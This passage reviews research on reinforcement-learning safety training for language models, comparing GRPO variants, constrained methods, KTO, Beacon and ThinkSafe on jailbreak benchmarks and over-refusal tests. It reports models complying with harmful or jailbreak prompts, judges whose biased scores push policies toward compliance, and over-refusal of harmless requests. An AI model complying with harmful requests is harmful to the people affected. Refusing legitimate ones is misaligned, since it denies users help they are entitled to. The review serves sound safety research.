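None of this supplies an absolute standard, because a check that every response fails contributes zero to every advantage. Subtracting the batch's average doesn't help either, because each group's advantages already add up to zero.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also suggest that GDPO can get a signal from three responses with equal totals, for example when two pass only the first check and the third passes only the second. With equal weights it can't, because the advantages from the two checks are exact opposites and cancel.

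In tests on tool use, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% under GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly, compared with 76.3%. Dropping the division from GRPO is simpler, but it left accuracy at 29.3% and correct formatting at 0%, so that remedy can fail badly when there are several rewards.

The paper also has a more useful idea for an absolute standard, which is to count a reward only if a more important one reaches a threshold. Mathematics training rewarded both correct answers and short ones, and the model learned to be brief first. Cutting the weight on brevity to a half barely changed this. When brevity counted only for correct answers, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

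A developer could likewise count helpfulness only for safe responses. Eight harmful responses would then all get zero for helpfulness, so the update would no longer favor the most useful instructions, but it would not make a refusal more likely.

### Constrained GRPO in practice

Girgis and colleagues set the cost to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so each limit is a maximum violation rate. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan driving routes, with limits of 1% on causing collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. The table shows results on real scenes. The overall score runs from 0 to 1.

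| Method | Stayed in drivable area | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.651 |
| GRPO, zero reward after any violation | 80.0% | 0.612 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 88.7% | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalized separately | 92.8% | 0.774 |

Separate normalization did best at 92.8%, still well short of the 99% target. Giving zero reward after any violation did worse than no training, probably because plans with very different faults all got the same score.

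The GSM8K experiment made correctness a constraint and brevity the main reward. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the separately normalized version solved 88.7% of problems, compared with 76.8% for GDPO, though its answers were twice as long. PPO with multipliers solved 89.1%, so the main advantage of the separately normalized version over critic-based methods is that it needs less compute. The method has already been used in other fields, and *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) includes it in a comparison of clinical agents.

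Han tested safety directly, on a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The limits were 10% harmful responses to harmful prompts and 10% refusals of harmless ones. The table gives the rate of harmful responses to 1,037 held-out attacks, as judged by an independent language model and averaged over three runs.

| Advantage rule | No limits | Limits, original scores | Limits, corrected scores |
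|---|---|---|---|
| Combine, then normalize | 8.9% | – | 10.2% |
| Normalize separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| No division | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

In the first row, the multiplier on harm rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without making the policy safer, as expected from the algebra. With separate normalization and corrected scores, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on 100 held-out prompts. By comparison, instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests cut harm to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of harmless requests.

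The correction matters because enforcing a limit requires scores that are accurate in absolute terms, not just correctly ranked. If a scorer overstates a rate by b, the multiplier settles where the true rate equals the limit minus b. The scorer estimated the refusal rate at 18% when it was 2%. To satisfy a 10% limit, the true rate would have had to be −6%, which is impossible, so the multiplier on refusals kept rising and pushed the policy to comply with requests. Han fixed this by fitting a correction to a few hundred labeled training responses.

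In another test, Han distorted a second scorer's outputs without changing their order. Inflating the scores drove both multipliers to their maximum, while deflating them switched the multipliers off and left harm at 12.2%.

The study provides little evidence about all-unacceptable groups, because Han mostly kept them out of training. Han sampled four responses to each of 598 candidate prompts and kept only the 130 prompts that produced both harmful and harmless responses. A prompt on which the original model complied all four times never entered training, so it couldn't even raise the multiplier.

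### Letting correctness decide the sign

*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standard separate in another way when training models to write mathematical proofs for the checker Lean. On problems with a low pass rate, Lean's verdict determines whether an advantage is positive or negative, and secondary scores for brevity and lack of repetition determine only its size. If S is a response's secondary score, rescaled so that the group's lowest is 0 and highest is 1, a correct proof gets an advantage of +S and a wrong one gets −(1 − S).

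With the harm scores as the secondary scores, this rule assigns −1, −0.6, −0.4 and 0 to the four harmful responses from earlier. The least harmful response gets no direct reinforcement, but it can still gain probability from the penalties on the others, as it does under CoRPO.

An 8-billion-parameter prover solved 25 of 644 university-level competition problems before this training. It solved 31 after training with the sign rule alone, 27 with GRPO and a correctness reward, and 24 with GRPO when the secondary scores were added in. Resampling failed groups until a correct proof appeared, up to a fixed number of tries, helped more than penalizing failures with the sign rule, raising the total to 36 on its own. With the complete method, which also makes extra updates on proofs found by resampling, the prover solved 46.

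### Labels for single responses

Some losses need no group. *KTO* (2024), short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, trains on single responses labeled desirable or undesirable. Let r be the log-ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, and let z be an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference overall. The loss is

w_good · (1 − σ(β(r − z))) for a desirable response, and
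w_bad · (1 − σ(β(z − r))) for an undesirable one,

where the weights w set how much each kind of label counts and β sets the sensitivity. Eight harmful responses with undesirable labels all get a downward push, whatever their siblings did. The push fades as a response becomes less likely. With β = 0.1 and z = 0, it drops to less than a fifth of its initial strength once the log-probability has fallen by 30. This avoids the unlimited penalties that can destabilize other methods, but KTO doesn't determine where the removed probability goes.

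It also depends on labels that reflect an absolute standard. *KTO* suggests applying a threshold to ratings, which would provide such a standard. In its experiments, however, it labeled the winner of each preference pair desirable and the loser undesirable, an assumption it describes as naive. The milder of two harmful responses would then be labeled desirable, so the labels would again fail to show that both were unacceptable.

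*KTO* reported that its method matched or beat DPO at every model size tested, as judged by GPT-4. Later work casts doubt on how far such rankings generalize. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), which counts KTO as a DPO variant, compares 20 such variants under identical conditions and finds that the ranking of training algorithms changes with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, a method related to GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points. Researchers still build on KTO where it is natural to label outputs one at a time. *Step-KTO* (2025) applies such labels to the steps of mathematical solutions, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to code.

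### Using raw scores outside the update

The software has the raw scores before it subtracts the group's average, and developers can use them for other purposes. Han used them to choose training data, and dynamic sampling does the same. Dai and colleagues tracked which safety prompts their model had solved and adjusted the mix before each round. Verma's advice to log all-wrong and all-right groups separately also comes from actual training runs.

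Automatically sending human reviewers every group in which all responses score low would go further, but this is a proposal, not a documented part of these methods. Dai and colleagues had people label responses in every round, but they used the labels as general training data. Han had one person label 200 evaluation responses to check the judge, not to investigate failed groups.

A review system would need a log of each group's best score or number of passes as well as its mean. Eight responses that each score −0.5 have the same mean as six that score −1 and two that score +1, but the second group contains two acceptable responses. One failed group is weak evidence that a policy almost never responds safely. A policy that responds safely 20% of the time fails all eight attempts 17% of the time, but it fails three groups in a row only 0.5% of the time. A policy that responds safely 1% of the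 time fails three groups in a row 79% of the time, so three consecutive failures would be a reasonable trigger for review.

The log can't be more reliable than the judge. In Han's audit, the judge flagged only 72% of the responses that the human annotator considered harmful, so reviewers should also sample groups that appear to have passed.

Developers commonly test models for safety before release. A stricter proposal is to block the release of any model that fails a fixed test, using prompts kept out of training and a judge that never supplied the rewards. The test should limit the failure rate on each prompt as well as the average. A model that always complies with 20 of 1,000 harmful prompts and refuses the rest has an average failure rate of 2%. It could pass a 5% limit on the average even though anyone who sends one of those 20 prompts gets a harmful answer every time.

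Blocking a release protects users but doesn't change the policy, so developers would still have to train it on the prompts it failed.

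## Tests on harmful prompts

Most of the remedies so far were designed for mathematics or factual questions. Chen and colleagues compared several of them on harmful prompts in October 2026. Changing how GRPO computes its advantages made almost no difference to safety. A method that also gave the model safe answers to imitate cut the average error from 15.52% to 1.88%, but the results don't show how much of that improvement came from the safe answers.

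### Unsafe answers that persist and spread out

Chen and colleagues first applied plain GRPO to Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The training used harmful prompts, groups of eight responses to each prompt, and a pass-or-fail safety reward. In half of the groups, all eight responses were unsafe.

That is far more than chance would produce if every prompt were equally hard. A policy that responded safely to every prompt 24% of the time, the rate in one of the later runs, would produce an all-unsafe group only 11% of the time. The failures therefore seem concentrated on particular prompts, where the model complies consistently.

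On the hardest prompts, the share of unsafe responses stayed high throughout training while those responses became more varied. Chen and colleagues call this unsafe diversification. They measured the variety with semantic entropy, which is higher when sampled responses differ more in meaning.

Their second theorem offers an explanation. Some versions of GRPO include an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses so that it keeps exploring. When all the rewards in a group are equal, only this bonus and the KL penalty still act on the policy, so training maximizes

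−λ_KL · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ_H · H(π),

where H is the entropy and the two λs are weights. Expanding both terms gives

λ_KL · Σ π(y) log π_ref(y) − (λ_KL + λ_H) · Σ π(y) log π(y).

Maximizing this while keeping the probabilities' sum at one gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α, with α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H).

If both weights are positive, α is below one, which moves the probabilities closer together. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, so α is one half and each probability becomes proportional to the square root of its previous value. Three unsafe responses with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% would move to 70%, 22% and 7%, leaving the policy as unsafe as before but making its unsafe answers harder to predict.

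The theorem applies only to training with an entropy bonus. Without one, α is 1 and the KL penalty only pulls the policy back to the reference model. The original GRPO has no entropy bonus, and Chen and colleagues don't report a run without one, so the diversification they saw may depend on their settings.

The theorem also assumes that every response the policy can produce is unsafe. In the earlier three-option example, where the policy refused 0.1% of the time, the same formula would raise refusals to 2.2%. An entropy bonus can therefore make a rare refusal more likely. With real text, it could raise or lower the refusal rate, because harmful answers can take many more forms than short refusals, and flattening the distribution favors the kind of response with more forms.

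### How Beacon works

Beacon, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, trains on a mixture of harmful and benign prompts. Each prompt goes through these steps:

1. The policy writes eight responses.
2. A reward model called ArmoRM scores each response for safety, usefulness and honesty, taking both the reasoning and the final answer into account. On a harmful prompt, the reward is the safety score. On a benign prompt, it is the safety score or the average of all three scores, whichever is lower, so a safe but useless refusal earns little. A response in the wrong format gets 0.
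3. The software computes the usual GRPO advantages and pairs the highest-ranked response with the lowest, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. It keeps the three pairs with the widest gaps, which always means dropping the fourth- and fifth-ranked responses.
4. If the prompt is harmful, the software adds a supervised loss that makes a safe reference response more likely, including its reasoning.
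5. If the prompt is benign, the software adds a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the model as it was before safety training.

Only the supervised loss trains the policy on an acceptable response it might never have sampled. The GRPO part of the update can still reinforce the least harmful of eight harmful responses, and dropping the middle two doesn't prevent this.

The safe references come from Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*. They had each model write its own refusals and removed any that Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, labeled unsafe.

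### Results on Qwen3-8B

Three of the tests, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, consist of harmful requests. The model answered each request once, and Llama-Guard-3 judged whether the answer was harmful. The fourth, XSTest, uses safe prompts that a cautious model might refuse, and counts the refusals. The average safety error is the unweighted mean of the three harmful-answer rates and the XSTest refusal rate.

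| Method | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Safe prompts refused | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.05% | 4.47% | 38.35% | 0.40% | 19.57% |
| GDPO | 28.74% | 2.56% | 31.50% | 1.60% | 16.10% |
| NGRPO | 27.08% | 2.56% | 32.30% | 2.40% | 16.09% |
| GRPO | 27.74% | 2.24% | 30.10% | 2.00% | 15.52% |
| Supervised training plus GRPO | 23.24% | 1.89% | 23.24% | 1.60% | 12.49% |
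| ThinkSafe | 9.14% | 0.32% | 7.35% | 1.20% | 4.50% |
| Beacon | 3.99% | 0.32% | 2.00% | 1.20% | 1.88% |

The HarmBench and WildJailbreak figures for supervised training plus GRPO are identical, which may be a copying error. Beacon also scored highest on four reasoning benchmarks, averaging 80.64% compared with 78.07% for GRPO.

The comparison between GRPO and NGRPO comes closest to isolating the problem of all-unsafe groups, because NGRPO penalizes these groups without giving the policy a better response to learn from. NGRPO did no better than GRPO. This fits the earlier analysis, in which penalties mostly move probability to other ways of complying. But NGRPO's settings were developed for mathematics, and different ones might have worked better here. GDPO's result is less informative, because GDPO is designed to balance several rewards, not to correct groups in which every response fails.

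Beacon's lead over GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of GRPO's inability to signal that every response was unacceptable, because Beacon changes four things at once. Beacon receives a safe answer to every harmful training prompt, whereas GRPO receives only scores. Beacon also uses that answer even when some of the policy's own responses didn't fail.

ThinkSafe gives an idea of how much the extra data contributes. It uses only supervised training on the references and achieves about 85% of Beacon's reduction in error. It also does much better than supervised training plus GRPO. Either that method used different supervised data, or the GRPO stage undid much of the benefit. The paper doesn't describe that data, so we can't tell which.

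### Results on other models

GRPO's effect varied widely between models. The table shows the average safety error on the same four tests.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58% | 24.94% | 5.05% | 1.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57% | 15.52% | 4.50% | 1.88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73% | 24.69% | 29.46% | 16.26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10% | 16.12% | 19.09% | 6.27% |

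GRPO helped most on the two models that started out least safe, and it beat ThinkSafe on both. A high rate of harm therefore doesn't by itself prevent GRPO from working. These two models may have produced more mixed groups, but Chen and colleagues don't report safety rates by prompt, so this explanation is untested.

On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, GRPO improved the harm rate on HarmBench to 18.77%, slightly lower than Beacon's 20.93%. But the model also refused 25.60% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 0.40% when trained with Beacon.

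### What the ablation supports

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with some of Beacon's components removed. The last column shows how often each model responded safely to harmful prompts.

| Version | Average error | Safe prompts refused | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 5.16% | 10.20% | 24.34% |
| Filter and safe references | 2.36% | 14.40% | 49.74% |
| Everything except the filter | 5.42% | 1.40% | 50.46% |
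| Everything except safe references | 4.68% | 1.60% | 50.38% |
| Everything except separate rewards for benign prompts | 2.04% | 7.80% | 50.32% |
| Everything except the benign KL penalty | 2.25% | 6.60% | 50.34% |
| Full Beacon | 1.88% | 1.20% | 50.64% |

The first two rows support Chen and colleagues' account. Adding safe references doubled the share of safe responses and cut the average error by more than half. It also made the model refuse more safe prompts, but the separate rewards and the benign KL penalty then corrected this.

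The fourth row weakens that account. Without any safe references, the other components brought the share of safe responses to 50.38%, almost the same as in the full method. Adding the references still helped, lowering the average error from 4.68% to 1.88%. But most of the improvement was possible without them, so the policy must have been able to find safe responses to many of these prompts by itself.

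One possible reason is that the experiment that found half of the groups contained only unsafe answers used pass-or-fail scores, while Beacon uses graded ones. Graded scores rarely tie, so even a group of unsafe answers usually has a best one. If safer-sounding answers resemble refusals, reinforcing the best one can move the model toward refusing.

The filter's effect is harder to explain. The filter only drops the two middle responses in each group, yet removing it hurts performance more than removing the safe references. With only the filter, the error is 5.16%, a third of plain GRPO's 15.52%. Dropping two responses whose advantages are usually small shouldn't have such a large effect, so the two runs may have differed in some other way, such as the reward.

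At least one figure can't be right as labeled. The table lists an average error of 2.36% for a model that refuses 14.40% of safe prompts, but those refusals alone would bring the average over four tests to at least 3.60%. That row may average different tests from the others. The share of safe responses is also puzzlingly low for a model that gave harmful answers to at most 4% of the requests in each benchmark.

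A cleaner experiment would first find the prompts on which the original model fails all eight times. It would then train three copies of the model with the same graded rewards: one with GRPO alone, one that adds safe references on only those prompts, and one that adds them on only the other harmful prompts. Comparing the copies on the prompts where the original model always failed would show whether the references fix the all-unsafe groups or just add good training data.

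### The judges

Llama-Guard-3 helped to select the safe references and also scored the harm tests, so a model that imitates the references might learn to write what this classifier accepts. Chen and colleagues checked this on Qwen3-8B with two other judges, GPT-6 and human annotators. Beacon's error was 2.10% according to GPT-6 and 1.94% according to the humans, while GRPO's was 16.45% and 16.78%. Lee and colleagues instead used another classifier, WildGuard, to select the references, and the error rose only from 4.50% to 5.05%. The large differences between methods are therefore unlikely to result from the use of one particular classifier.

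ArmoRM provides Beacon's rewards, but the method never compares them with a minimum acceptable score, and GRPO discards their absolute level anyway. The absolute standard comes from the labels that mark prompts as harmful and from the reference answers that Llama-Guard-3 accepted. If Llama-Guard-3 accepts a subtly harmful answer as a reference, the supervised loss will teach the policy to give it.

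### Refusals the model can already write

To produce the references, Lee and colleagues placed an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. They then trained the model to give the same response without the instruction. For benign prompts, they used the model's ordinary answers.

With the instruction, 99.8% of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful prompts passed the classifier, as did 95% of responses from the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. These models could nearly always write an acceptable response but didn't when given the prompt alone. This supports the earlier inference that, on most harmful prompts, a group fails because of what the policy tends to write, not because the task is hard. Lee and colleagues point out that this may not hold for models that have never had safety training.

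They also ran a test without the instruction, sampling five ordinary responses to each prompt and keeping the prompt only if all five were safe. Qwen3-8B's average error after training was 21.3%, slightly worse than before. If a model responds safely to a prompt half the time, this rule keeps the prompt only 3% of the time, so nearly all the training examples come from prompts the model already handles well.

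Lee and colleagues explain why a model's own refusals are good training targets. Let α be the model's chance of giving an acceptable response, and let p⁺ be its distribution after removing every unacceptable response. For any distribution r that contains only acceptable responses,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺).

The first term is the minimum change needed for the model to become acceptable, which is 6.9 for a model that responds acceptably once in a thousand attempts. The second is the extra change needed to match r, and it is zero only if r is p⁺. References from another model usually make this term larger. The refusal instruction also increases it, because it changes which refusals the model tends to write.

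In a comparison on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, GRPO lowered the average error from 48.2% to 37.0%, and ThinkSafe lowered it to 29.7%. GRPO did worse even though its reward included an estimate of the response's safety from Llama-Guard-3, the judge in the harm tests. GRPO also took 21.3 hours, compared with about three for ThinkSafe, but scored slightly higher on reasoning (45.7% versus 44.0%).

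### When GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) wanted to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer without weakening its mathematics. They also used an instruction to get safe responses, but kept it throughout training, as a system prompt to refuse harmful requests. They removed it for testing because users of an open model may not include one.

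The model showed no learning from GRPO on 30 prompts, half of them harmful. The original model gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time. After GRPO, the reported rate was 21.3% with 30 training prompts, 19.5% with 100, 17.4% with 500 and 15.2% with 1,000, the last of which was not measurably different from the original. The smaller runs were exploratory and may have differed in other settings.

Latif and colleagues suspect that unanimous groups were the cause, but they did not report how many groups had zero advantages. Their explanation also mostly concerns groups in which every response was acceptable. With the system prompt in place, a harmful request could produce eight refusals with full reward, and a benign one could produce eight equally helpful answers. Training used each of the 30 prompts about 80 times, so the model may have had nothing left to learn from most of them. Without the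 system prompt, the model could still comply with harmful requests, but training never sampled those responses.

Evolution strategies did better with 30 prompts. The method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores each copy on ten prompts and moves the parameters toward the copies that scored well. With an added pull toward the original parameters, it reduced unsafe responses to 9.9%. The comparison with GRPO isn't controlled, because this run generated 90,000 training responses and the largest GRPO run generated 19,200. Both also had only one training run, and the same model judged responses in training and testing.

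Evolution strategies also score each copy relative to the average of all 30. But a copy can score differently from that average by refusing a prompt that the others answer, even if each copy would respond the same way eight times in a row. If all 30 comply equally, this method has no signal either.

### Where GRPO made a model safer

*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO worked well on models that read both images and text. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the safety score rose from 88.1 to 99.6 on FigStep, a set of jailbreak attacks, and from 89.9 to 93.9 on a test of whether the model notices dangerous combinations of image and text. Refusals on a test of oversensitivity fell from 27.0% to 24.3%. Supervised training on another safety dataset raised those refusals to 98.3%, so examples of safe behavior can also teach a model to refuse too much.

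The conditions were favorable because groups in which every response was unsafe were probably uncommon. The original model was already fairly safe, and the training prompt included instructions to assess the image, the text and their combination step by step, then refuse if the combination was unsafe.

The reward also gave partial credit for recognizing danger. A response that correctly labeled a request unsafe but answered it anyway could earn 0.5, while one that mislabeled the request and answered it earned 0. GRPO could therefore reinforce the ability to recognize unsafe requests, which refusal depends on, even in a group where all eight responses complied. Rong and colleagues don't test that case separately.

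*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) examines models trained with GRPO in environments that can reward harmful behavior. It explains that GRPO can reinforce only behavior the model already produces, so a model that consistently refuses produces few harmful responses to reinforce. This protection isn't dependable, because safety training reduced or increased harm depending on the environment's design. A single harmful response among eight refusals would also get a large positive advantage if the environment rewarded it.
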